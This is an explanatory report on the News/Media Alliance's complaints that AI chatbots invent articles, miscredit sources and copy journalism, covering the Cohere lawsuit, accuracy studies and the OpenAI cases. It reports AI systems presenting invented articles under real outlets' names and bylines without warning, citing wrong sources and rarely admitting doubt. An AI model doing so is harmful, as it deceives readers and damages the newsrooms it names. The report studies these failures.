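# The News/Media Alliance on AI fabrication, false attribution and harm to news brands

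## The News/Media Alliance and its three complaints about AI output

The News/Media Alliance is a nonprofit trade association of newspaper, magazine and digital publishers in the United States and abroad, based just outside Washington, D.C. It counts more than 2,200 member organisations. In comments to the US Copyright Office, the News/Media Alliance (2023) said its members account for nearly 90 percent of the country's daily newspaper circulation. It argues that generative AI systems, programs such as ChatGPT that compose text on request, harm its members by copying journalism without payment and by putting the names of real publications on material they never ran. Danielle Coffey, its president and chief executive, has presented much of this argument to Congress.

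The Alliance wants AI developers to pay for licences to its members' articles, to be required by law to disclose what they copied, and to be legally liable for what their systems produce. In *Statement of Danielle Coffey*, a paper for a Senate forum on AI, Coffey (2023) asked Congress to make explicit that Section 230 does not cover AI-generated text. Section 230 is the 1996 provision that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Coffey reasons that a website hosts other people's words, while an AI system generates its own.

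All of this makes the Alliance an interested party. According to its Copyright Office comments, American newspapers' revenue from circulation and advertising fell from $57.4 billion in 2003 to about $20.6 billion in 2020, and AI licences offer the industry a new source of income that it badly needs. The Alliance also proposes to make AI more reliable by using the journalism its members sell. In a second *Statement of Danielle Coffey*, Coffey (2024) told senators in January 2024 that AI could fill the information supply with errors "if not curbed with quality content that comes from news publications". The members are not opposed to AI, and many use it for headlines, outlines and first drafts that a human then reviews. None of this makes the complaints false, but evidence gathered by the Alliance, its lawyers or its members' investigators needs checking against evidence from other sources.

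### How a language model comes to write a news article

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its developer collects an enormous body of writing, much of it from the web, removes duplicates and offensive material, and splits the rest into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. In training, the model predicts each next token in this text, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right prediction more likely. The finished model is a very large set of these numbers, with no documents to consult, although it can reproduce some passages almost word for word, mostly those that appeared many times in the training text. To answer a question, it calculates how likely each possible next token is, picks one with a little randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

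Suppose a user asks a language model for a Guardian article by its headline. If the article appeared after the developer collected the training text, the model cannot have seen it. But the model has learned from many other Guardian articles how they open, how they quote witnesses and what their bylines look like, and it can keep predicting likely next words in that style. The user may therefore receive a fluent article, with a date and a reporter's name, that nobody at the Guardian wrote. People usually call this hallucination. Developers can further train a model to reply that it does not have the article, but this does not always work.

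In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, the system first searches for relevant documents and adds their text to the model's input beside the user's question. The model then predicts an answer based on that input. This brings in news from after the training date and reduces invention, because the most likely continuation now follows the source. It also makes copying very easy, because when the input contains a whole article and the user has asked for that article, the most obvious answer is to repeat it.

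### Three complaints, three kinds of harm

Publishers tend to combine complaints that are easier to understand separately. When members of the News/Media Alliance went to court in 2025, Roger Lynch, the chief executive of Condé Nast, objected in the Alliance's announcement to content being "stolen, distorted and trafficked", which covers at least two different complaints.

One complaint is that AI systems make up articles and attribute them to real news outlets. Because no original article exists, there is usually nothing for copyright to protect, and any damage is to the outlets' reputations.

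False attribution occurs when an AI system credits real material to a publication that did not produce it. The reader may still get accurate information, but the newsroom that did the work loses the credit, and another newsroom has to stand behind text it never checked.

The publishers also object to verbatim reproduction, in which the system repeats a real article exactly or almost exactly, even when it credits the source correctly. In Advance Local Media's *Complaint* (2025), which opened the members' lawsuit, they argue that a correct credit makes matters worse because a reader who sees a trusted name has less reason to visit the original. They add that a stored copy can keep circulating after the newsroom has corrected the article. They make a similar charge about what they call substitutive summaries, which stay so close to an article that nobody needs to open it.

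The distinction has legal consequences. Verbatim reproduction falls under copyright law, and the publishers have tried to bring fabrication under trademark law. Wrong credit does not clearly fit any claim in their lawsuit, because the copyright counts concern copying and the trademark counts rest only on fabricated articles.

### The filings of 2023 and 2024

The News/Media Alliance's case against AI began with copying and gradually came to include false attribution. *How the pervasive copying of expressive works*, its white paper of October 2023, argues that training a model on articles without permission infringes copyright and is not fair use, the American doctrine that allows some unlicensed copying. The Alliance commissioned an analysis that found that publisher content's share of popular training collections is 5 to almost 100 times its share of a general scrape of the web. The Alliance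 takes this as a sign of how much developers value news.

The white paper discusses hallucination over several pages, as a step in its copyright argument. Copyright protects the way an author expresses a fact, but not the fact itself. Developers say that their models only learn facts. The Alliance replies that a system that had learned facts would not get them wrong so readily, and concludes that the models hold the wording instead. Its examples include Bing's chatbot misquoting a New York Times theatre review and Google's Bard crediting the Times with a political endorsement it never made. It also cites experiments by Berglund and colleagues on what they named the reversal curse, in which GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was.

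This is not a strong argument. A model that can name the mother has stored a fact, even if it can retrieve it in only one direction. An invented article is also odd evidence that a model retains wording, since it shows at most that the model lacked or did not use the real article's wording. The passages where GPT-4 nearly repeated published articles are the white paper's better evidence for retention. Its three closing recommendations, none of which deals with false attribution, are that developers disclose their use of expressive works, that industry and policymakers recognise unlicensed commercial training as infringement, and that publishers be able to license efficiently and on fair terms.

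The Alliance says little about brands in the comments it submitted to the Copyright Office on October 30, 2023, with the white paper attached. In the introduction, it twice accuses AI developers of "tarnishing" publishers' brands, both times in a sentence about unlicensed use of articles, but does not explain how the tarnishing happens.

Coffey gave the explanation a month later, in a paper for the Senate forum of November 29. Coffey argued that AI output "devalues publisher brands by muddying the source of the original content", and that it attributes information, true or false, to publishers and journalists who had nothing to do with it. This covers both fabrication and false attribution. Coffey's reason for publishers to care about either is that news organisations verify what they print and accept responsibility for it, and their brands have value because readers know this. Even here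 the passage is short, and most of the paper concerns copying, licences and disclosure.

Coffey's testimony to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee six weeks later, on January 10, 2024, gives the point even less space. It mentions hallucination once, as a danger to public information, makes no trademark claim, and omits the earlier passage about devalued brands. Its main subjects are the advertising market, training on paywalled articles, and output that contains "full verbatim copies" of members' work.

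Senators then sent written questions. In *Questions for the Record*, Coffey remarked in passing that AI products are already "disturbingly prone" to hallucination and predicted that they would become less reliable as the newspapers they draw on shut down. Senator Josh Hawley asked about OpenAI's description of word-for-word reproduction as a "rare bug". Coffey answered that such reproduction was "a feature, not a bug". The publishers' later complaint against Cohere attributes the same phrase to one of that company's founders, who was talking about the opposite failing, the hallucinations of models that work without retrieval.

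### The suit against Cohere

On February 13, 2025, fourteen publishers sued Cohere in federal court in Manhattan. Cohere is a Canadian company that sells language models, mainly to businesses, and was valued at more than $5 billion. The plaintiffs were Advance Local Media, Condé Nast, The Atlantic, Forbes, The Guardian, Business Insider, the Los Angeles Times, McClatchy, Newsday, the Plain Dealer, Politico, The Republican, the Toronto Star and Vox Media. All are members of the Alliance, which organised the case but is not a plaintiff. Axios' *News publishers sue Cohere for copyright and trademark infringement* called this the first official legal action the Alliance had organised against an AI company.

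The complaint has four counts. Two are for copyright infringement, one against Cohere directly and one for its part in infringement by its users. The other two arise under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute. One is for trademark infringement and the other is for false designation of origin, which means misleading the public about where a product comes from. These counts gave the Alliance's complaint about brands a legal form that its earlier filings had lacked. Most of the document is still about copying, with 36 numbered paragraphs on the facts of copyright infringement and four on those of trademark infringement.

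The publishers list more than 4,000 articles and ask for up to $150,000 for each work infringed, which puts the theoretical maximum above $600 million. Coffey told Axios that a recent Copyright Office change that made registration faster for digital publishers had helped them identify thousands of examples and so claim damages of this kind.

Cohere's spokesperson, Josh Gartner, called the suit "misguided and frivolous" and said that the company would have welcomed a conversation about the publishers' concerns before they filed. Several plaintiffs, including The Atlantic, Condé Nast, Vox Media and the parent company of Politico and Business Insider, had by then made agreements with OpenAI, a competitor of Cohere. The publishers see these agreements as proof that a market for licences exists and that Cohere declined to pay for one.

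Advance Local Media and the other plaintiffs allege that Cohere's system both reproduced their articles word for word and invented articles, depending on a setting on Cohere's chat page. With "Use Tools" selected, the model could search the web, and the plaintiffs say it delivered complete or nearly complete articles, including some from the same day. With "Just Chat" selected, the model answered from its training alone. They say that a request for a named article would then "often" produce an invented one, with no warning to the user, because the model didn't have the text.

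The division is imperfect. A request for a Newsday article from January 2019 returned a copy with a timestamp of December 2021, which the publishers suspect Cohere had kept from its training collection. These are also allegations by one side, about a product as it was in 2024. But they fit how such systems are expected to work, and they mean that a developer cannot answer the charge of copying by pointing to the inventions, or the charge of invention by pointing to the copies.

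The publishers ask the court to bar Cohere from training on their articles and to stop its search tool from retrieving them. This remedy may not prevent false articles, because a model under both restrictions would be in much the same position as "Just Chat", the setting in which they say it invents articles. The publishers answer that Cohere could program the model to prevent this and chooses not to. So if they won everything they ask for, a request for a Guardian article should end with either the model refusing or Cohere licensing the article, and the Alliance has sought licensing from the start.

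In November 2025 Judge Colleen McMahon allowed the trademark claims to proceed, as the law firm Thompson Coburn noted in *Cited and Indicted* (2025).

### Back to copyright

Since the Cohere suit, the Alliance has also filed amicus briefs, which offer a court an outsider's view, in copyright cases. On November 26, 2025, the News/Media Alliance (2025) supported Thomson Reuters on appeal against Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters' legal material to build an AI research tool. In August 2026, the Alliance joined two publishing associations in a case about the use of books to train Mosaic's models.

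The largest of these disputes combines the suits of The New York Times, other news publishers and book authors against OpenAI and Microsoft. The Alliance filed its brief in that case on October 30, 2026, with the National Newspaper Association, the National Press Photographers Association and the investigative newsroom ProPublica as co-signers. Editor and Publisher's *News/Media Alliance files amicus brief in news publisher suits against OpenAI* said the publishers object to the use of their content without permission, both to train AI systems and to produce real-time answers through RAG. On November 6, Judge Sidney Stein approved the filing of 56 amicus briefs (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). The main question, which the parties have asked Stein to decide without a trial, is whether training on copyrighted work is fair use, and AI's fabrication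 of articles has little direct bearing on it.

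## Invented articles and wrong credits: how often, and who is blamed

Publishers use "misattribution" to mean several different errors, four of which are worth distinguishing. The rates researchers report depend heavily on which errors they count.

Invented articles include the supposed Guardian report about a massacre that serves as the main example in the suit against Cohere.

A distorted article is a real one with invented contents. Computing's *BBC releases damning research into AI news accuracy* recounts an example. Apple had a feature that summarised news alerts, and one of its summaries, based on a BBC story, falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, who was accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. The BBC had reported no such thing. Apple shelved the feature early in 2025.

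A wrong credit attributes a true report to the wrong source. *How ChatGPT Search (Mis)represents Publisher Content* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2024) describes a case in which researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave ChatGPT a quote from a Washington Post article and asked for its source. ChatGPT named the New York Times. When they asked again, it named the Post and supplied a working link.

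Finally, a link can be dead or made up. When journalists asked ChatGPT whether Turkey is in the European Union, it linked to a Wikipedia article on "European Union Enlargement Goals for 2040". Ponsford (2025) reported in *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong* that no such article exists and that the EU has no official policy of that name.

Unlike a dead link, which readers notice as soon as they click it, an invented article gives no immediate sign that something is wrong. The outlet credited with it may have to disown a whole article it has never seen.

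### The Guardian article about the wrong massacre

On October 7, 2024, the Guardian published "'The pain will never leave': Nova massacre survivors return to site one year on", about the attack on the Nova music festival in Israel on October 7, 2023. According to the publishers' complaint in *Advance Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc*, Cohere's chat service produced a different text when asked for this article with web search turned off. The prompt was only "Give me", the newspaper's name and the headline.

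The answer began with a statement that it was an excerpt from an article "originally published on June 29 2022 in The Guardian by Luke Harding", a real Guardian correspondent. It repeated the headline with one word added, changing "Nova massacre" to "Nova Scotia massacre". It then described the 2020 mass shooting in Nova Scotia, Canada. This probably happened because the model had no copy of the real article and the words "Nova" and "massacre" appeared together in its training text mostly in reports from Canada.

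Much of the account is true, including the gunman's name, the death toll of 22 and the name of the police officer he killed. But its central figure is Tom Bagley, who was in fact one of the people murdered. The account portrays him as a retired teacher who wakes to a neighbour's phone call, finds a burning police car in his driveway, and returns a year later with other survivors and the Canadian prime minister. It also quotes him as saying "The pain will never leave", which the model could have taken from the headline in the prompt. The dates don't fit either, since an article from June 2022 places the shooting "exactly a year ago".

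The text includes the sentence "The Guardian has spoken to many of those caught up in the tragedy", but the newspaper did not do that reporting. It ends with an offer to continue the article, without a warning that no such article exists. When the News/Media Alliance announced the suit, Anna Bateson, the chief executive of Guardian Media Group, described complete hallucinations as "even worse" than verbatim copies.

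Cohere asked the court to dismiss most of the case, arguing that the publishers had manufactured it by using a demonstration tool and stylised prompts. Judge McMahon answered that evidence from a plaintiff's own investigators is enough at the pleading stage, when a court assumes that the alleged facts are true. Neither side had to show how often ordinary users receive invented articles.

Cohere's objection is weak as a denial that the problem exists. The Guardian prompt doesn't trick the model, and a person who had seen the headline could easily type the same words. The objection is much stronger on frequency, because asking a model for a named article that appeared after its training, with search switched off, is close to the surest way to get an invented one. The publishers say that Cohere's system will "often" respond like this, but in their paragraphs on fabrication they give no rate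 and identify no ordinary reader who received such an article. They attached more examples as an exhibit, but lawyers selected those examples, so they can't be used to estimate a rate.

### Tests by the Tow Center and the broadcasters

Independent researchers have counted chatbot errors more systematically, but they have mostly not measured how often a chatbot makes up a whole article. They ask chatbots to identify an article or answer a question about the news, so their tests measure wrong credits, distorted contents and bad links.

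In a test published in November 2024, the Tow Center took ten quotes from each of twenty publishers and asked ChatGPT's new search tool to name the source of each one. It chose quotes for which Google or Bing would return the original among the first three results. ChatGPT's answer was partly or wholly wrong for 153 of the 200 quotes, and only seven answers acknowledged any doubt. More than a third of all answers contained an incorrect citation. In one, ChatGPT credited a reader's letter in the Orlando Sentinel to an article in Time. Forty of the quotes came from publishers that blocked OpenAI's search crawler, the program that collects pages for the tool. Even if ChatGPT got all forty wrong, it also failed on at least 113 of the other 160, so blocking does not explain the result.

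OpenAI called the Tow Center's study "an atypical test of our product" and complained that the center had withheld its data. The test is atypical, since few people use a chatbot to find the source of a paragraph they already have. But the task is trivial for a search engine, and a chatbot that can't do it could reply that it can't.

In March 2025 the Tow Center published a larger version, CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, which tested eight tools with 1,600 queries. The researchers pasted in an excerpt from an article and asked for its headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60 percent of the queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37 percent for Perplexity to 94 percent for Grok 3. DeepSeek credited the wrong source 115 times out of 200, and 154 of Grok 3's citations led to error pages. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles and never declined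 to answer. Only Copilot declined more queries than it answered. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok got more right than the free ones but also more wrong, because they declined less often.

The Tow Center ran each query once, although the same prompt can produce different answers, and it warned against extending the results to all models or news organisations. The figures show that wrong credits were common in early 2025 on a task where errors were hard to excuse, but they do not measure how often everyday news answers contain wrong credits.

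*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, comes closer to ordinary use. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from audiences and included why the United States bombed Yemen. The broadcasters collected the answers in May and June 2025, and their journalists rated 2,709 of them for accuracy, sourcing, context, editorialising and the separation of opinion from fact.

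The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31 percent of answers, followed by accuracy problems at 20 percent and missing context at 14 percent. In all, 81 percent of the answers had a problem, whether significant or minor.

The 31 percent includes answers that gave no source and answers that cited a source which did not support the claim, so it is not a rate of false attribution. Gemini also raises the figure considerably, with significant sourcing problems in 72 percent of its answers, compared with 24 percent for ChatGPT and 15 percent each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the average for sourcing falls to about 18 percent, and the average for any significant problem falls from 45 percent to about 34 percent.

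A single answer can also contain several errors. Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Gemini presented a satirical radio sketch as fact, altered the wording of a quote from it, and linked to a Telegraph video that contained none of the information. The evaluator objected that the chatbot was spreading something false in Radio France's name.

The broadcasters' numbers warrant some caution. Each question began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which gave the assistant more chances to misrepresent that broadcaster. The raters worked for organisations that want AI companies to treat their content differently, and what counts as "significant" is partly subjective. Still, they checked claims against their own published stories, which they knew better than outside raters would.

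beSpacific's *AI assistants risk misleading audiences by distorting BBC Journalism* reposts findings from the BBC's first round of research, from December 2024. Among AI answers that cited BBC content, 19 percent introduced factual errors, and 13 percent of quotes sourced from BBC articles were altered or missing from the article cited. By the second round, the share of answers with a significant problem in the BBC's research had fallen from 51 to 37 percent.

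### The position in 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated either study in 2026. The EBU was still relying on the October 2025 figures when it called for binding accountability rules in July, as Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows. Newer research tests whether chatbots get the news right, which is a somewhat different question.

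Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots with web search over two weeks in February 2026. Each day they generated multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC reporting in six languages, 2,100 in all. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, with 95.6 percent correct, but its narrow lead over Grok 4, at 95.0 percent, means little because it had also written the questions. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet also passed 90 percent, while GPT-5 scored 85.0 percent and the older GPT-4o-mini 69.0 percent.

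This is a large advance, so the 2025 figures are a poor guide to what chatbots do now. But the multiple-choice format inflates their scores. When the researchers removed the answer options from a single day's questions, accuracy fell by 16 to 17 percentage points on average and by 11 to 13 for the best systems. Accuracy was also about ten points lower in Hindi than in any other language.

The chatbots did much worse when a question contained a small falsehood, such as a fabricated detail or a statement credited to the wrong person. On the American and Canadian questions, the leading models' scores dropped from 88–96 percent to 19–70 percent. The most vulnerable model accepted the falsehood 64 percent of the time and built an answer around it. This matters for publishers because readers misremember headlines and mix up who reported what. A reader might, for example, ask about "that Guardian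 investigation" when the story ran in the Toronto Star.

Another test from 2026 had much worse results. Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, and found at least one factual error in nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The two results are compatible because Suzgun and colleagues marked one detail per question, whereas a written answer about an election may contain a dozen claims and fails if any of them is wrong. If its errors were independent, a chatbot that gets 96 percent of individual claims right would make at least one mistake in 39 percent of twelve-claim answers.

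Chatbots' factual accuracy has improved a great deal since the Tow Center's tests, but there is no equally good measure of whether their credits have improved, and correct answers do not imply correct credits. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary of the February experiment, reports that Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5 percent of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2 percent and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in practically none, although every question came from a BBC story. The chatbots may have used other outlets' reports, so these figures don't establish false attribution. They do show that a chatbot can answer nine in ten questions about a newsroom's reporting without naming the newsroom.

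### Whom readers blame

An error harms a news brand only if people hold it against the brand. In their complaint, the publishers first allege that Cohere's conduct "has the potential to cause" enormous reputational harm, but later allege that the hallucinations already cause substantial harm. They offer no survey or example of a lost subscriber to support the later claim.

The best evidence on who is blamed comes from a BBC survey of 2,000 people in the UK. Ponsford reported that 36 percent said AI providers should ensure the quality of AI answers, 31 percent said government or regulators should set and enforce the rules, and 23 percent said news providers should carry responsibility for content associated with their name, even when an AI summary caused the error. When asked what seems to have been a more direct question, 35 percent agreed that the news source should be held responsible.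 The EBU and BBC add that 42 percent of adults would trust an original news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors.

Most people do not blame the outlet, but a large minority does, and some apparently lose trust in it without thinking it responsible. These are answers to a hypothetical question, and people are not very good at predicting their own reactions. The broadcaster that asked the question also had an interest in the result. The question was about summaries of real articles, and a reader who discovers that a whole article was invented may blame the AI company more, since the outlet had no part in it.

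A second survey, which Ipsos conducted with 1,000 people in the UK for AOP, a trade body for online publishers, looks at the same relationship from the other direction. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands they cite* (Reeves, 2026) reports that more than 90 percent trusted an AI answer when they completely trusted the source it cited, compared with about 25 percent when they were neutral about the source and about 10 percent when they completely distrusted it. This is a correlation, and publishers paid for the survey, but the gap is very large. If the figures are even roughly right, putting the Guardian's name on an invented article makes people considerably more likely to believe it.

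The most obvious fabrications are not necessarily the most harmful. Someone who asked about a music festival in Israel and received an article about Nova Scotia would notice the mistake immediately. A subtler invention misleads the reader straight away and may embarrass a person it misquotes, but it doesn't damage trust in the outlet until someone discovers it.

About half of Americans who get news from chatbots say they at least sometimes see news there that they think is inaccurate, according to Pew Research Center's *AI assistants often misrepresent news content*. They seem fairly tolerant of these errors. Researchers at Northwestern University told CJR for *AI Versus Accuracy* (2026) that users know the answers are imperfect but keep asking.

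Trust in news fell to 37 percent in 2026, the lowest since 2015, according to Advanced Television. That decline can't be attributed to AI errors on this evidence alone, because only 10 percent of respondents in the same survey used chatbots for news, and trust can fall for many other reasons. The surveys give a reason to expect brand damage, but nobody has yet measured it for a particular outlet.

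### Whether licensed journalism would reduce the errors

The Alliance's remedy rests on the premise that good journalism reduces hallucination. Solid evidence supports part of this. When Suzgun and colleagues switched off web search, accuracy fell from 89–97 percent to 51–61 percent on questions where guessing would score 20 percent. When a chatbot found the correct source, it almost always extracted the correct answer. Cohere presumably agrees, since it promotes retrieval as the way to get verifiable answers.

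Finding the right text helps, but a licence does not ensure that a chatbot will find it. In the February 2026 experiment, 38.8 percent of errors occurred because the chatbot failed to find relevant material, and another 32.7 percent because it found a different source on the same subject and answered from that. For example, the BBC's Hindi service had reported that Indians make up 7 percent of the world's merchant mariners, but the chatbot found an English-language industry site that gave the share as 10 to 12 percent, and answered 10 percent.

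In the Tow Center's tests, licensing deals did not guarantee accurate credit. Hearst, which owns the San Francisco Chronicle, had a content partnership with OpenAI, and the Chronicle allowed OpenAI's search crawler, but ChatGPT identified only one of ten excerpts from the paper and gave no link for it. Perplexity Pro had a partnership with the Texas Tribune but cited copies of its articles on other sites for three of ten excerpts. Time had agreements with both OpenAI and Perplexity and was among the publishers that chatbots identified most accurately. Perplexity's free version recognised all ten excerpts from paywalled National Geographic articles, although the magazine blocked its crawler and had no agreement with it.

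Ten excerpts per publisher are too few to show that licences make no difference, and these tests date from February 2025, when many of the agreements were new. The later evidence is mixed. Stanford's researchers point out that companies that respect the BBC's restrictions on scraping are at a disadvantage on questions drawn from BBC stories, so a licence might well help them. Yet Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored above 90 percent while citing the BBC in almost none of its answers, probably because other outlets had covered the same events. A licence should matter more for exclusive or local reporting, where no other outlet has the facts.

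A licence also does not oblige a chatbot to credit the right newsroom unless the contract requires it. Mark Howard, Time's chief operating officer, told CJR that its agreements were intended to secure accurate presentation, but that the AI companies had not committed to being 100 percent accurate. Publishers that want fewer false credits would have to negotiate for accuracy as well as payment, and agree with the AI companies on how to measure accuracy.

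## Word-for-word reproduction, including articles behind paywalls

When a chatbot repeats an article word for word, the text can come from its training data or from a page it has just retrieved. Text repeated from training tends to be old and fragmentary, while a retrieved article can be complete and published that same morning. Developers can block memorised passages by checking answers against known texts. For retrieved pages, the obvious safeguard is to limit how many words the system may take from one source.

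A substitutive summary changes at least some of the article's words. Whether that makes it lawful depends on how many it changes and what else it keeps from the original.

### Why facts are free and wording is not

It is well settled that copyright protects wording but not facts. In Feist v. Rural (1991), a case about copied telephone listings, the Supreme Court held that the labour of collecting facts does not make the collector their owner. OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), its main brief against the news publishers, relies on this principle to argue that no newspaper can stop ChatGPT from telling people that Gustavo Dudamel is the new music director of the New York Philharmonic.

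Without the rule, the first newspaper to report an election result could stop others from reporting it. But the rule is hard on publishers, because finding things out is often the expensive part of journalism. A competitor that rewrites a six-month investigation in its own words owes the original publisher nothing under copyright law.

In Nihon Keizai v. Comline (1999), the federal appeals court for New York held that an article does not infringe when it reports the same facts in a different arrangement, with different sentences and phrasing. A rewrite can still infringe if it keeps the original's structure and much of its language.

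### The copies in the Cohere case

Judge McMahon (2025), in *Decision and Order Denying Defendant's Partial Motion to Dismiss*, described 75 sample outputs from Cohere's model, Command, that the publishers attached to their complaint. The publishers allege that 50 include verbatim copies and that the other 25 mix verbatim copying with close paraphrase. Investigators working for the publishers obtained all 75, so the sample shows what Command could do but is weak evidence of how often it did so.

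These 75 sample outputs are separate from the more than 4,000 articles on which the publishers base their claim for damages. The Alliance's press release describes the 4,000 articles as examples of outputs, which makes the evidence of copying in Command's answers look more than fifty times larger.

In the most striking sample, Command allegedly answered the prompt "Tell me about the unknowability of the undecided voter" with eight of the ten paragraphs of a New Yorker article, very slightly altered. The prompt seems to echo a headline, but it doesn't mention an article or the magazine. If the allegation is right, a user could receive most of a New Yorker piece without trying to.

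Command also had an interface for technical users, with a panel called "Under the Hood" that showed the documents an answer drew on. Users could expand the panel to read each document in full. The publishers allege that these documents included paywalled articles from their websites. This allegation does not depend on what the model writes, since the panel could display a whole article beside a lawful two-sentence summary. The panel usefully lets users check an answer against its source, but a link would serve much of that purpose without giving the article away.

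McMahon did not have to decide how Cohere got past the paywalls. One known route is through websites that send the full article to the browser before running a script that checks for a subscription. Common Crawl, a nonprofit web archive that Cohere and OpenAI have both used for training, captures paywalled articles because its scraper never runs that script, according to PPC Land. The publishers suing OpenAI also list tools that outsiders built on its platform under names such as "Bypass Paywall" and "Remove Paywall", although the names don't prove that the tools worked.

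### The ruling on summaries

Cohere asked McMahon only to remove the substitutive summaries from the claim that it had directly copied articles word for word, not to dismiss the whole claim. Its lawyers argued that Command put facts into new sentences, and that any wording it did borrow was too little to matter. They cited Nihon Keizai for the idea that copying about 20 percent of an article is generally acceptable while copying well over half is not.

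Judge McMahon agreed that Cohere may republish the facts, and considered only the original elements in how the publishers presented them. She rejected the 20 percent rule because the court in Nihon Keizai disclaimed it, and said a court must consider the quality of what was taken as well as the number of words. The publishers alleged that Command kept their organisation, style and even punctuation, and some samples were nearly identical to the originals. The allegations and samples were enough to leave the question for a jury.

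The ruling helps the publishers less than it might appear to. Its main example of a "summary" is the New Yorker output, which is hardly a summary. McMahon did not have to decide whether an answer infringes if it conveys everything useful in an article in entirely new sentences. Under the law she applied, such an answer would probably be lawful. OpenAI says that Judge Stein has already rejected such a claim in its own case, because works do not infringe when they share only facts. The two decisions are compatible, because the Cohere samples allegedly share much of the articles' wording.

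McMahon also let the publishers proceed on the theory that Cohere is liable for its users' infringement. The judge applied a standard under which it is enough that a company knew or had reason to know of the infringement. The judge also accepted a separate theory that Cohere encouraged infringement by advertising Command as a way to get the news.

The Supreme Court's 2026 decision in Cox v. Sony, a case about an internet provider whose subscribers pirated music, weakens the first of these theories. The Court held that a company is not liable merely because it knows that some customers will use its service to infringe. It must have induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it. The publishers can still argue that Cohere did both, since they allege that it programmed Command to deliver copies. But showing that Cohere "had reason to know" of infringement will no longer be enough.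 Their direct claim, that Cohere itself made and displayed the copies, doesn't depend on Cox.

### How often ChatGPT repeats articles

The fullest evidence on how often word-for-word reproduction happens comes from the combined cases against OpenAI and Microsoft. The plaintiffs are The New York Times, the Daily News and its sister papers, Ziff Davis, the Center for Investigative Reporting and The Intercept. On September 4, 2026, all sides asked Judge Stein for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, based on facts that nobody can seriously dispute.

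OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the publishers' articles and found 24 verbatim reproductions. The publishers' experts ran their own searches. OpenAI reports these rates:

| Whose expert | Share of conversations | Per billion conversations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.00012% | 1,200 |
| The Times and the Daily News group | 0.00011% | 1,100 |
| Ziff Davis | 0.00002% | 200 |
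| Center for Investigative Reporting | 0.000008% | 80 |
| The Intercept | 0.000002% | 20 |

If each publisher's expert looked only for that publisher's articles, the experts' rates add up to about 1,400 per billion, close to OpenAI's figure. OpenAI says the longest passages anyone identified were 29 and 43 words, about a sentence or two. It also says that more than a billion people use its models. If each had one conversation a week, a rate of 1,200 per billion would mean about 62,000 reproductions a year, mostly very short.

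Both sides also tried to make the models repeat articles. OpenAI's expert asked about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no verbatim copying in more than 68,000 answers. The expert also used prompts designed to extract text from 19 articles and recovered 2.3 percent of their content on average. The publishers' experts used more than 250 million prompts, including on models and settings that ordinary ChatGPT users cannot reach. OpenAI says they extracted partial text from fewer than 2.6 percent of the works, and on average less than 4.4 percent of each of those works. OpenAI compares this with the Google Books case, in which the plaintiffs extracted 16 percent of a book from Google's search tool and still lost.

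This is strong evidence that ordinary users rarely receive memorised articles, but weaker evidence that the models don't contain them. The publishers assert 10.8 million works, so "fewer than 2.6 percent" could still be more than 200,000 articles from which somebody can extract at least a fragment.

The rates also leave out most of what the Alliance complains about. They are shares of all conversations, including those about recipes and computer code, so they do not show what happens when somebody asks for a news story. They describe ChatGPT with its safeguards on, and OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for old articles. A search for matching strings of words also misses close paraphrases, and it misses an invented Guardian article because there is no original to match.

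The most important gap is retrieved text. OpenAI's lawyers elsewhere cite 68 alleged reproductions in 108 million conversations. That total equals the sample of 20 million plus two older collections of 78 million and 10 million. The publishers say no conversations in the older collections used retrieval. If so, more than four-fifths of the conversations could not have shown the kind of copying Cohere is accused of.

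The 68 reproductions are also part of a dispute over credit. The publishers claim that OpenAI illegally removed bylines and copyright notices when it prepared web pages for training, and that this hid the source of any text ChatGPT later repeated. OpenAI replies that its software kept the readable body of each page and discarded the rest, with no aim of removing credits. Its expert judged that the source would have been obvious to the user in 63 of the 68 cases, often because the user had supplied part of the article. OpenAI adds that the publishers' experts ran no experiment on whether a model trained on bylines would credit its sources better. That criticism seems fair, and the experiment would be worth running for reasons unrelated to the lawsuit.

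### The dispute over the logs

On July 9, 2026, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly hiding and destroying evidence about its training data and ChatGPT's answers. Their motion (News Plaintiffs, 2026) alleges that OpenAI told the court in 2024 and 2025 that it had no practical way to search its training data or chat logs for their articles. In April 2026, OpenAI employee Vincent Monaco testified about an internal effort called Project Giraffe. The plaintiffs say the project had already built such search tools and had collected 78 million conversations by June 2023.

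Project Giraffe also produced a filter that could block copyrighted text. Most of the publishers' account of what OpenAI did with this filter after the Times sued in December 2023 is redacted. If OpenAI tightened the filter then, earlier versions of ChatGPT would have repeated articles more often than later logs show, and the 78 million older conversations would be better evidence of how often this happened.

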